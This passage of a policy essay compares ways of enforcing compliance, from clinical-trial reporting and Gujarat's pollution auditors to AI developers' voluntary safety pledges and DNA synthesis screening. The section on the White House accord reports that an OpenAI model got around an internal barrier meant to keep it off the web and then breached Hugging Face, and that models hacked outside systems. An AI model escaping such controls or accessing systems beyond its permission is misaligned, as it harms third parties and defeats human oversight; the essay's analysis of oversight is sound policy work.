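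More than 3,000 trials appeared to have missing or incomplete results in March 2026. Even if the FDA fined one of them each year for a full year's delay, at $10,000 a day, the expected fine would be only about $1,200 per trial. TranspariMED, which campaigns for trial transparency, blames the way Congress wrote the law, because officials have to study each trial's files to determine whether the law covers it. Research policies that define dangerous work vaguely could cause the same difficulty.

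The law may have some effect even without fines. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* found results for 46% of these universities' trials, but for 77% of those covered by the law or an NIH policy. This is only a correlation, and the covered trials may also have had more money and staff.

Drug companies seeking approval for a new product complied much more often. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* examined trials of neuropsychiatric drugs. The registry had results for 10 of 101 trials from before the law and all 41 from afterwards. The comparison exaggerates the change, because the registry did not accept results until 2008. But complete reporting is striking in a system that imposes no fines. The companies needed the FDA's permission to sell their drugs, so they probably didn't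 want to risk a dispute with it over missing results.

Companies and universities behave differently under the same law, so the size of the fine can't explain the difference. In France, where European rules also allow fines, 69% of private-sector trials completed in 2021 had results on a registry within three years, compared with 21% of public-sector trials, according to Prescrire's *Will clinical trial registries finally contain all results?* (2026). TranspariMED argues that reporting a failed treatment does little for an academic's career.

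### What reminders can do without a fine

In March 2026 the FDA emailed more than 2,200 companies and researchers about missing results. Its commissioner accused companies of suppressing unfavorable findings. Wicks and Clissold, lawyers in this field, think results more often go missing because of missed deadlines, staff turnover and unclear responsibilities. If they are right, a reminder could fix many of the breaches.

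*Improving research transparency with individualized report cards* describes a 2014 randomised trial in which researchers emailed the investigators of some completed drug trials about their duty to post results. Six months later, 24% of those trials had results on the registry, compared with 14% of a control group. The reminders raised the posting rate by about ten percentage points, but about three-quarters of the trials whose investigators were emailed still had no results.

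*Beyond Publication Bias* (Hoces de la Guardia, Miguel and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment in economics. Of 5,057 hypotheses that economists had registered before running their studies, only 42% had public results. Contacting authors directly increased that share by 6.2 percentage points. Raising awareness had no significant effect, and adding an offer of research assistance did not improve on direct contact alone. This last result counts against a simple version of the capacity view, although the studies were eight or nine years old and help might have been more useful earlier.

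Both experiments tested whether people would finish a task they had left undone. Reminding a virologist to send a plan to the university's committee could work the same way, if the virologist doesn't mind what the committee decides. A reminder probably wouldn't sway someone who is avoiding the committee on purpose, because that person already knows about the duty.

### Responsible Care before and after certification

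After gas from a pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984, the American chemical industry's main association created a programme called Responsible Care. Its members promised to follow codes on pollution and safety. At first nobody outside the companies checked whether they did, and the association had no effective penalty for those that didn't.

King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* compared members with other chemical companies. Lenox told the Duke Chronicle (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002) that they had sampled 1,500 companies and allowed for differences in plant size and products. Members reduced their pollution significantly more slowly than the industry as a whole. Economists later compared similar plants. In several of their estimates, members' toxicity-weighted air pollution rose 7% to 9% relative to non-members'.

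*The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) describes three problems that could produce this pattern. Companies with poor records may join to improve their image (adverse selection). After joining, they may relax because nobody is checking (moral hazard). They may also leave the expensive work to other members, whose efforts improve the reputation of the whole industry (free riding).

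Only the second and third problems would mean that membership made companies behave worse. Companies chose whether to join, so the comparison can't establish how much each problem mattered. It does show that membership is a poor guide to performance, as it was in the test of DNA suppliers.

In the mid-2000s the association began requiring members to have their management systems certified by outside auditors. There is less evidence about what this achieved. King writes in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, published by the Tuck School of Business, that successful programmes often use third parties to check compliance. He also cites a federal report that credited his and Lenox's research with helping Responsible Care achieve its promise. This is informed opinion and does not measure the effect of certification on pollution.

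A management system certificate shows that a company has procedures, but not what it emits. Members also choose and pay their certifiers, an arrangement that failed badly for pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Since 1996, many of Gujarat's most polluting factories have had to hire a private auditor each year. The auditor visits three times, measures air and water pollution, and sends a report to the state regulator. The system had strict safeguards on paper. Each team could audit no more than 15 factories a year, a firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and auditors could lose their licence for filing a false report.

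The method of payment undermined those rules, as Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) explain in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*:

1. A factory could choose its auditor and make payment depend on a favorable report.
2. Auditors with a reputation for leniency were therefore more likely to get work.
3. If both sides already knew what the report would say, measuring pollution was a waste of money, so an auditor who skipped it could charge less.
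4. An honest auditor had to charge more and might deliver worse news.
5. The regulator knew that the reports were unreliable and barely read them, so there was little risk of getting caught.

Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000 to carry out. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

The researchers worked with the regulator to test a new system at 473 factories in 2009 and 2010. They randomly assigned about half to the new system and left the others under the old rules. Under the new system, the researchers chose each factory's auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Independent engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning the factory. In the second year,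 auditors whose readings matched these checks more closely earned more.

Under the old rules, 29% of the readings the researchers checked were false reports of compliance. Many were just below the legal limit, where they would attract less attention than a suspiciously clean result. The new system reduced such false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

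Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, which is modest compared with the differences between factories. The dirtiest factories made the largest cuts, which makes sense because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for factories far above the limit. Accurate audits would probably have had less effect if the regulator had been as reluctant to punish as the FDA.

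The new auditing system made reports more accurate but did not increase the share of factories that submitted one. In the treatment group 70% did so each year, compared with 74% and then 64% in the control group, and neither difference was statistically significant. Some of the factories that did not submit an audit had a valid exemption, but others risked closure, the official penalty.

Because the researchers assigned factories at random, it is safe to say the new system caused the changes in reports and pollution. But they introduced its parts together, so the experiment can't show how much randomly assigning auditors, paying them centrally or repeating their measurements would achieve alone. Duflo and colleagues expect the parts to depend on one another. For example, a factory could still bribe a randomly assigned auditor if nobody repeated the measurements. If repeat measurements were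 the only change, auditors would still have a reason to please the clients who hired them.

The companies that run biosafety committees for clinics are paid by the clinics they oversee, just as Gujarat's auditors were once paid by the plants they inspected. Auditors hired by AI companies have the same conflict of interest. Paying reviewers from a central fund could remove it, but a second opinion on an experiment is less conclusive than a second pollution reading, because two biologists can disagree about whether a mutation is dangerous without either being careless or dishonest. Placing test orders with DNA suppliers largely avoids this problem.

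### Comparing the three kinds of check

A funder or journal can check every project before it pays or publishes, auditors can check a random sample later, or officials can rely on a large fine that they seldom impose. Suppose that screening a project costs a laboratory $500 and that any check would reveal a failure to screen. If a funder checks every project before paying, a penalty just over $500 makes screening worthwhile, and a short delay to the grant might cost the laboratory that much. If auditors check one project in five, the penalty has to exceed $2,500. If officials fine one offender in 3,000, it has to exceed $1.5 million.

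This arithmetic favors checking before payment, but such checks are usually shallow. A clerk can see that a form contains a registration number or a committee's approval, and little else. Random audits cover fewer projects, so they can examine each one more closely. That makes them better for finding out whether screening is effective, while checks before payment are better for getting everyone to screen at all.

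The timing of a check also matters. Wellcome could release its money as soon as a researcher put the missing paper online, so a breach was easy to repair. A journal that discovers late registration can't repair the breach, because the trial has already enrolled patients. It has to reject what may be a valuable trial or ignore its own rule. A journal that asked for proof of a biosafety review would have the same problem, since the dangerous experiment would already be over. A funder can avoid this problem by asking before the work begins.

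A check before payment or publication is also weaker if people can go elsewhere. Authors whom *The BMJ* turned away usually found another journal, but few American biologists could replace NIH funding. A fine applies to everyone the law covers, even if it is rarely imposed. The California figures are consistent with many people obeying such a law even when fines are rare, but they can't show that the threat of a fine was the reason.

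The evidence for random audits is the strongest of the three because it comes from an experiment, although the audits in Gujarat were part of a larger package. The evidence for checks at payment or publication comes from changes over time, and is quite convincing for the sudden rush to register trials in 2005 but less so for open access. Nobody has tested how trial reporting would change if the FDA regularly imposed its fines, so the low compliance under the present system is evidence only against unused fines.

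The 2026 US research policy combines a check before funding with possible random audits. Universities would not pay the auditors, an advantage over Gujarat's old system. But the auditors would start from the researcher's own paperwork, whereas the engineering colleges in Gujarat visited the factories and took their own samples.

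## Whether AI developers keep voluntary safety commitments

American biologists have to satisfy the NIH because few could replace its money. AI developers have no comparable funder and pay for research out of investment and sales. In September 2026, OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). No ethics panel can withhold that money the way Stanford's could withhold its grants.

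Only a handful of companies build the most capable models. Peer pressure should be easier in such a small group, as it apparently was among the flu researchers who paused their work in 2012. But an AI developer that delays a model for more safety tests may lose customers to a rival, a risk the flu researchers did not face because they were not selling anything.

Breaking a purely voluntary pledge brings no sanction, so under the deterrence inequality a company keeps its pledge only if the other benefits exceed the cost. That cost depends on what rivals do. Suppose keeping the pledge means delaying a model, which would cost the company $1 billion if its rivals went ahead and $100 million if they also waited. If the delay would be worth $500 million in reputation and avoided accidents, the company should wait only if it thinks its rivals are at least 56% likely to wait too.

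### The White House and Seoul pledges

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies followed that September, and Apple became the sixteenth in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024). They promised to:

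1. have their own staff and outsiders attack their models to look for dangers, such as help with biological weapons (known as red-teaming);
2. share information about risks with governments and each other;
3. protect unreleased model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which would let a thief run it;
4. reward outsiders who report flaws;
5. develop ways to mark AI-made sound and images;
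6. publish what their models can and can't do;
7. do research on risks to society;
8. use AI to help with society's greatest challenges.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the July version covered only models more powerful than any already released. A company that always trailed the leader could have released every model without the pledge applying. The September version covered any model more powerful than the company's own previous best. Neither version included a way to check what the companies did.

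The promises at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 were closer to a screening rule. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists 16 original signatories, including companies from China, France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Each promised to publish a safety framework with thresholds at which a risk would become "intolerable". The law firm Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* adds that they agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The companies were to release the details before a summit in France in early 2025.

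### How 16 companies scored

Wang and colleagues split the White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. Model weight security, for example, had three: cybersecurity for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff could access the weights. The researchers searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024, partly with an AI search tool, and ignored leaks and press reports. They gave a company a point only if they found public evidence. Two of them separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 363. The whole team settled the rest.

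OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators. Anthropic scored 80%, Google 77% and Microsoft 73%. The average was 53%, and Apple came last with 13%.

Some points were easy to earn. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which also helps to promote the models. Every company also got a point for joining an information-sharing forum, because all 16 belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. But only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements that let the institute examine their models directly. Fourteen companies got full credit for marking AI-generated audio and images, though several of them made no models that produced either.

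The companies scored worst on model weight security, averaging 17%, with 11 scoring zero. Together they earned eight of a possible 48 points, and six of those went to Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. Only Anthropic disclosed a programme against insider threats.

Some of the zeros are less worrying than others. Some signatories hardly develop models, so they have few weights to steal. Meta publicly released the weights of its main models, although it still had a reason to protect them before release. Wang and colleagues accept that some commitments made little sense for some companies, and recommend tailoring future commitments to each company's role.

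### Early signing, Forum membership and company size

Companies that signed earlier scored higher. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of the most advanced models, also scored higher, averaging 74% against 41% for the other ten companies. These two apparent predictors are almost impossible to separate because every Forum member signed in the first round.

| When signed | Forum member? | Companies | Average score |
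|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Yes | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | 74% |
| July 2023 | No | Inflection | 37% |
| September 2023 | No | Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI | 45% |
| July 2024 | No | Apple | 13% |

Inflection is the only company that signed early without joining the Forum, and it scored lower than the average for the September group. This suggests that signing early made little difference on its own. But Inflection is only one company, and most of its staff had left for Microsoft in March 2024, so it may have had too few people to carry out its commitments.

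Forum membership earned some points directly. One indicator was whether a company took part in a forum that shared information on risks, and most of the seven companies that met it did so through the Forum. But each indicator is worth 3.3 percentage points, so this explains only about a tenth of the gap. The Forum also publishes technical guides, which may have helped members keep their promises. Its four founders joined in the same month they signed the White House commitments, so it's equally possible that companies already interested in safety chose both to join and to sign.

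Company size alone doesn't explain the scores well. Apple and Nvidia were two of the most valuable companies in the world at the end of 2024, and they scored 13% and 50%. Anthropic, a start-up founded in 2021, scored higher than Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Apple had also signed only five months earlier, but the September group had signed more than 15 months earlier.

The six Forum members all built large general-purpose models. Companies like these need red-teamers and model reports anyway, at least to reassure customers, and would probably have scored well without any pledge. The researchers could test this by applying the same 30 indicators to what the companies had published before July 2023. If the Forum members were already 30 points ahead, the White House mostly recruited companies that were already testing and reporting on their models, much as the DNA consortium may have recruited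 members that were already screening.

### Whether silence means inaction

The study measures what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. Only the sixth commitment required companies to publish anything, and a company with excellent security might not describe it publicly, to avoid helping thieves. Apple is known for secrecy, so its score may reflect that more than its safety practices.

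Wang and colleagues concede that companies may have kept promises without telling anyone. They reply that the companies made these promises publicly to earn public trust, and that each can raise its score by publishing more. They add that at least one company met each of the three indicators for weight security, so it must be possible to disclose something about security without helping anyone steal the weights.

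The reply is more convincing for some commitments than for others. A reward for reporting flaws can't work if nobody knows about it, so the eight companies that scored zero on third-party reporting very probably broke that commitment. Low scores on weight security are much weaker evidence of a broken commitment, since a company can secure its weights without telling the public.

Public disclosures can also make a company look better than it is. OpenAI earned all three points for red-teaming. But Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* cites a whistleblower's account, first published in *The Washington Post*, that OpenAI rushed through its internal tests of GPT-4o in a week and planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracks AI companies, told Transformer that most companies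 technically met most commitments but often carried them out weakly. Google, Microsoft and Meta, for example, offered rewards for reporting flaws but excluded "jailbreaks", tricks that get a model to ignore its safety rules.

Even if companies kept every pledge, this would not show that the pledges caused their conduct. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, explaining what they did and whether they would have done it anyway. Anthropic already has a web page that matches its promises to its actions, and other developers could easily do the same.

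### Safety frameworks after Seoul

The Seoul promise is easier to check, because a company has either published a framework or not. Sixteen companies signed at the summit and four joined later. According to *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, 12 of the 20 have published a framework and six have not: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. IBM has only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covers only AI that runs on its devices.

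Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks before the Seoul summit, so the summit did not prompt those. Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta and Microsoft published theirs in February 2025, around the time of the French summit. The deadline seems to have prompted these five companies to publish, although there was no penalty for missing it.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the 12 frameworks as they stood in December 2025. Not all of them contain what the companies promised in Seoul. Nine set capability thresholds, nine have conditions for halting deployment and eight have conditions for halting development. Only six have all three: those of Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Of the 20 signatories, therefore, 60% had published a framework, but only 30% had published one with all three elements.

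The documents were poor by the standards of older industries. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the same 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practices already in use among its peers would have scored 54%, so most could have done much better without inventing anything, even if low scores are natural in such a young field. The study also found many commitments too vague to tell whether a company had kept them.

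Newer grades are not much better. A panel of outside experts graded nine developers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. The highest grade for safety frameworks was B-, and five of the nine developers received a D or lower.

### When rivals do less

Several developers reserved the right to relax their safeguards if competitors had weaker ones. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic's October 2024 policy had a similar clause, on the reasoning that Anthropic would add little to a danger a rival had already created. In February 2025 Google DeepMind warned that its adoption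 of some protections might depend on whether the rest of the field adopted them.

Meta's threshold can have the same effect without mentioning competitors. According to METR's comparison, Meta considers whether its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. If a new Meta model could help a small group make a biological weapon and no other tool could, the model would be over the threshold. If a rival then released a model that gave the same help, Meta's would no longer be unique and might fall below the threshold without having changed. OpenAI measures biological risk against the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind against a world without generative AI, so a rival's release does not move their thresholds.

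Defenders of these clauses argue that a careful company that stops alone achieves little, because its customers will move to a less careful one. But every pledge then depends on the least careful developer, which may never have signed anything. The company that wants to relax its safeguards also decides whether its rivals have given it reason to.

Companies can also change their commitments. METR's *Published company policies* shows that Anthropic introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and replaced it with version 2.0 after 13 months. It issued version 3.0 in February 2026 and has since reached version 3.4. In version 3.0, Anthropic dropped its unilateral promise to stop training more capable models if it couldn't make them safe enough. It explained that the world could end up less safe if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards. Anthropic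 now separates the steps it will take alone from those it recommends to the whole industry, and publishes regular risk reports.

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers were more critical of such changes, concluding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause, as reported in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Those are four of the six companies whose frameworks had met the main terms of the Seoul pledge in December 2025. The institute called for a pause on advanced AI in 2023 and is likely to judge such changes harshly, but anyone can check its conclusion by comparing the old and new texts.

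The timing fits the argument of Downs and his colleagues that compliance is high while promises require little sacrifice. In 2023, a promise to stop at a dangerous threshold required almost none, because models were nowhere near it. By early 2025, OpenAI was warning that some of its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Promises to pause were then more likely to require a company to give something up, and within about a year the leading developers had loosened them. But competition had also grown, so it is hard to tell which explanation is right.

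Some revisions strengthen a framework. Google DeepMind's version 3.0, from September 2025, added harmful manipulation to the dangers it covers. All 12 frameworks in METR's comparison provide for updates as knowledge improves. Outsiders could tell whether a revision strengthens or weakens a framework by scoring each version on the same 65 criteria. They would still need to check whether the company's practice had changed too, because a company can weaken a promise and keep testing as before.

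### Legal backing in Europe and California

European and Californian law now make parts of these voluntary frameworks mandatory. The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models sold in Europe, wherever the developer is based. A company can show that it complies by following a code of practice published in July 2025. Signing the code is optional, and Meta refused, but companies that don't sign must still obey the Act.

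The code is more precise than the Seoul pledge. METR quotes its requirement that signatories define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale, and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. The words "implement" and "comply with" make it illegal to publish a framework and then ignore it. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, whereas the European maximum for a developer with $50 billion in yearly revenue would be $1.5 billion.

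The California law still lets a company weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic released version 3.0 of its policy the month after the law took effect, so the law evidently didn't prevent a major revision. The law may have made the company's reasons easier to find, although Anthropic had usually explained its changes before.

Punishing companies for breaking their own promises also gives them a reason to promise less. A developer that commits to "appropriate" testing is much harder to prosecute than one that commits to 200 hours of tests by outside biologists. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its framework seemed to require. OpenAI replied that the framework required the safeguards only for models that could also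 work alone for long periods, and admitted its wording was ambiguous. Europe's code reduces this problem because officials and outside experts wrote the requirements.

It is too early to tell whether either law has made models safer. The Commission has had its powers for only four months, and companies may have changed their practices in 2025 because they expected it to get these powers. A better test would be to compare developers that signed the Seoul pledge but had no framework, such as Mistral and Zhipu. If those that sell in Europe now write frameworks and the others don't, the law is the likely reason. Researchers would have to ask regulators as well as search websites, because a company can give the Commission a framework without publishing it in full.

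### The White House accord and its auditors

On 29 September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI. President Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing", according to Basu. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it only "a start".

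*Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) describes four layers of control that the companies agreed to. Each company should have internal controls that track dangerous capabilities and stop models from launching cyberattacks, and a dedicated team to run them. An outside auditor should verify that the controls work, and an independent board committee should read the auditor's reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

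Deutscher notes that the six companies already had several of these practices in place. By the standard of Downs and his colleagues, those parts of the accord are shallow. Having these practices also doesn't guarantee safety. In August OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had got around an internal barrier meant to keep it off the web and had then breached the AI company Hugging Face. A dedicated team may not be enough either, since *The New York Times* reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems.

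The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, they agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026. They also agreed to have minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the same date.

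These dates are more specific than anything in the 2023 commitments, but a company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the pledges are still voluntary and that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. The auditors may start work a month before any minimum standards exist, and the companies will write those standards themselves. Each company will also choose and pay its own auditor, the arrangement that produced so many false reports in Gujarat.

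The accord improves on the 2023 commitments in some of the ways Wang and colleagues recommended. It targets a small group of companies with broadly similar risks, although Nvidia mainly makes chips. An auditor could also find out what companies do instead of what they disclose. But the reports go to the board, and no published deadline covers their public release. Chris Painter of METR told Transformer in 2024 that the industry would eventually need "external assessments with teeth". The accord's assessments will be external, but it is unclear what would happen to a company that failed one.

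The threat of regulation may supply some of the missing pressure, as it did when DNA suppliers were agreeing on their protocol. The accord mentions possible future "laws or regulations", and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering giving the accord legal force. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that in October the task force told developers to report incidents and warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility". The task force's 120-day term will end around the middle of February 2027 unless it is extended, which would leave about two weeks after the last deadline to check what the companies had done.

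Amazon and Microsoft offer a rough comparison group. Both made the 2023 and Seoul commitments but did not sign the accord. If the six signatories have working auditors by the middle of 2027 and these two don't, the accord probably made a difference. If all eight have them, the cause is more likely to be customers, investors or European law. Counting auditors would measure only formal adoption, so a useful further check would be to ask each company for one example of a model it delayed or changed because of an auditor's findings.

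## Whether funding rules reach private and foreign research

A funding condition binds only those who take the money, and the people most likely to misuse biology may never ask for any. Mehta and Hopkins mention an illegal laboratory that federal agents discovered near Las Vegas, which presumably had no federal grant. The White House accord has a similar limit, because it covers only the six AI companies that signed it.

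A funding rule might still reach such a laboratory through its suppliers. If a DNA company has to screen orders from federally funded customers, it may find it simpler to screen every order. A White House policy issued on 5 November 2026 will test this idea.

### How the November 2026 synthesis policy works

The policy replaces a 2024 framework under which suppliers mostly vouched for their own screening. It came 15 months after the deadline in President Trump's executive order. The Nuclear Threat Initiative and CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* describe the new system in much the same way:

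1. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, writes the standards, maintains the list of sequences of concern, and tests the systems that screen orders.
2. The health department, working with the agriculture department, publishes a list of "Adherent Suppliers" that meet the requirements.
3. Anyone who receives federal life-science money, directly or through another recipient, may buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesisers only from suppliers on that list.
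4. The supplier verifies who the customer is and submits every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of DNA or RNA) to a screener that NIST has verified.
5. The screener reports flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI, and the supplier reports any concern it can't resolve.
6. The supplier keeps its records for at least eight years.

For example, a biologist with an NIH grant who needs a 900-letter gene will have to buy it from a listed supplier. If the gene resembles part of a toxin, the supplier will ask what it is for. The FBI will apparently hear about the order even if the biologist has a good answer.

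Benchtop machines must block any job that a verified screener has not authorised, except for limited offline use. The 2024 framework covered only the sale of these machines.

A buyer who breaks the rules faces much the same penalties as under the July 2026 research policy, including loss of federal funding for up to five years and liability under the False Claims Act. A supplier that takes no federal money would presumably risk only removal from the list.

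The government is phasing the policy in over 340 days, so it takes full effect in October 2027. That schedule depends on NIST, whose duties are "subject to the availability of funding". Drew Endy of Stanford welcomes the move from voluntary screening to verification but is unsure that NIST will get enough money to do so much work so quickly, according to 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese account of a report in *Science*. If NIST verifies screeners late, universities could reach their purchasing deadline with few approved suppliers.

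The public list may also help malicious buyers guess which suppliers might let an order through. Monrad and colleagues want enough uncertainty about screening to make this difficult. Universities need to know which companies are on the list, but publishing it also lets anyone see which companies are not. Some unlisted companies may screen well without having sought approval, which would preserve a little uncertainty.

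### Whom the policy leaves out

Privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals may still buy synthetic nucleic acids from any provider. Under the policy, officials should implement it in a way that "encourages its applicability to all synthetic nucleic acid orders", but according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative it offers no means of doing so.

A university that receives federal funds would probably have to use listed suppliers even for projects that foundations fund, because both accounts describe the duty as falling on the recipient of federal funds and not on each purchase. The July 2026 research policy similarly requires universities to report hazardous work that others fund.

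Some gaps would remain even if every buyer had a federal grant. Kevin Esvelt of MIT, who supports the policy, objects that it doesn't cover orders shorter than 50 letters, which a buyer could spread over several suppliers. Monrad and colleagues agree that screening gene-length orders is no longer enough on its own, because of new methods for assembling short strands. Gigi Gronvall points out that the rules for benchtop machines apply only to new ones. The policy encourages but doesn't require manufacturers to buy back or exchange the many machines already in laboratories.

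### When a supplier would screen everyone

The spillover argument is that suppliers serving both federal and private customers will apply one procedure to all of them. 王 reports that Esvelt hopes for this. The Nuclear Threat Initiative agrees this may happen but notes that nothing requires it. "Every order" in the fourth step therefore seems to mean every order the policy covers, and CITI Program likewise refers to "applicable orders".

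Spillover depends partly on price. Suppose a gene costs any supplier $95 to make, screening adds $3, and each supplier takes a $2 profit. A company that screens charges $100, while a rival that doesn't charges $97. The screening company has 10,000 orders a year, 6,000 from federally funded laboratories and 4,000 from private customers.

The company could screen every order and lose some private customers to the cheaper rival. Or it could run two procedures and sell unscreened DNA to private customers for $97. But then it would have to find out how each customer is funded, and it could lose its federal business if it made a mistake. If running two procedures costs $5,000 a year and each private order earns $2 in profit, the second procedure is worthwhile only if the company would otherwise lose more than 2,500 private orders a year. If most private customers will pay $3 more to stay with a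 supplier they know, the company will screen every order.

The rival has no federal customers, so the funding rule gives it no reason to start screening. It can benefit from the public trust that other companies' screening protects without paying for screening itself. It might also gain customers if the first company raises its prices to cover screening. Zakaria and colleagues add that suppliers with little or no screening can offer faster delivery and less paperwork, which may attract customers whose orders other suppliers would question.

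Harmless customers might switch to a rival that asks no screening questions and charges $97 instead of $100, but someone who wants to avoid those questions would pay far more. Even strong spillover from funding rules therefore offers limited reassurance, because it would mostly reach suppliers that could lose federal customers.

### How much of the market the rule could reach

Mehta and Hopkins estimate that American customers make 30% to 40% of the world's purchases of synthetic DNA. Federally funded laboratories make only some of those purchases, because drug companies and contract research firms are also major buyers. If the American share is 35% and federally funded laboratories make a hypothetical 40% of American purchases, the rule directly covers 14% of the world market.

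A law covering every sale to an American customer would reach much further. Mehta and Hopkins think such a law could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of global orders. That is more than the American share of purchases, so their estimate depends on foreign suppliers also screening some orders from customers elsewhere. *Competitive Compliance* (Hovde, Weathers and Franz, 2026) puts the American market share at 55%, but the market report it links to gives almost exactly that figure for all of North America.

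Evidence of spillover abroad is mixed. The 2024 framework required federal grantees to buy only from suppliers that followed it, yet by January 2026 only one Chinese company had attested to following it, according to Hovde and colleagues. Other Chinese suppliers belong to the industry consortium and say they screen. The missing attestations are weak evidence against spillover because the framework was in doubt for much of that time. President Trump had withdrawn the order behind it and then called for a replacement, so suppliers had little reason to attest quickly.

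Hovde and colleagues also cite an expert estimate that 20% of synthetic DNA orders go unscreened. This figure may just be what is left after subtracting the consortium's old claim to 80% of the market. If so, it assumes that members screen every order and non-members screen none.

A direct test would be to send each listed supplier two identical test orders, one from a federally funded laboratory and one from a private company. If suppliers questioned both equally often, the rule's protection would extend to private sales too. NIST already plans to test suppliers and could include this comparison.

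### Why large suppliers support a law

In the price example, a law requiring both companies to screen would raise the rival's price to $100. The first company would keep its customers, and if it already screened everyone, it would pay nothing extra. Commercial interest is therefore enough to explain why major American suppliers, including Twist and Ginkgo, have endorsed bills that cover the whole market, though they may also worry about misuse.

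A law could also specify how much screening is enough. Hovde and colleagues interviewed DNA suppliers and scientists who buy from them, and nearly all said that uncertainty about what is enough was the biggest burden of screening. Suppliers worried about spending more than their competitors, and scientists didn't know which orders a company would flag or what documents it would ask for. Industry representatives also worried about suppliers' shared reputation.

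Support for mandatory screening extends beyond the industry. An open letter published on 3 June 2026 and reproduced in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) asked Congress to require screening and recordkeeping. Its signatories included life scientists, AI developers, national security experts and former White House officials. They argued that records would let investigators trace a threat to its source even if no single order had looked suspicious.

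### The case against a law

The main objection is regulatory capture, in which established companies shape a rule to keep out competitors. Suppose compliance costs every supplier at least $100,000 a year for staff, audits and legal advice. That is at least $1 per order for a company with 100,000 orders a year and at least $100 per order for a start-up with 1,000. The large company could support the law out of concern for safety and still gain from its rival's difficulty.

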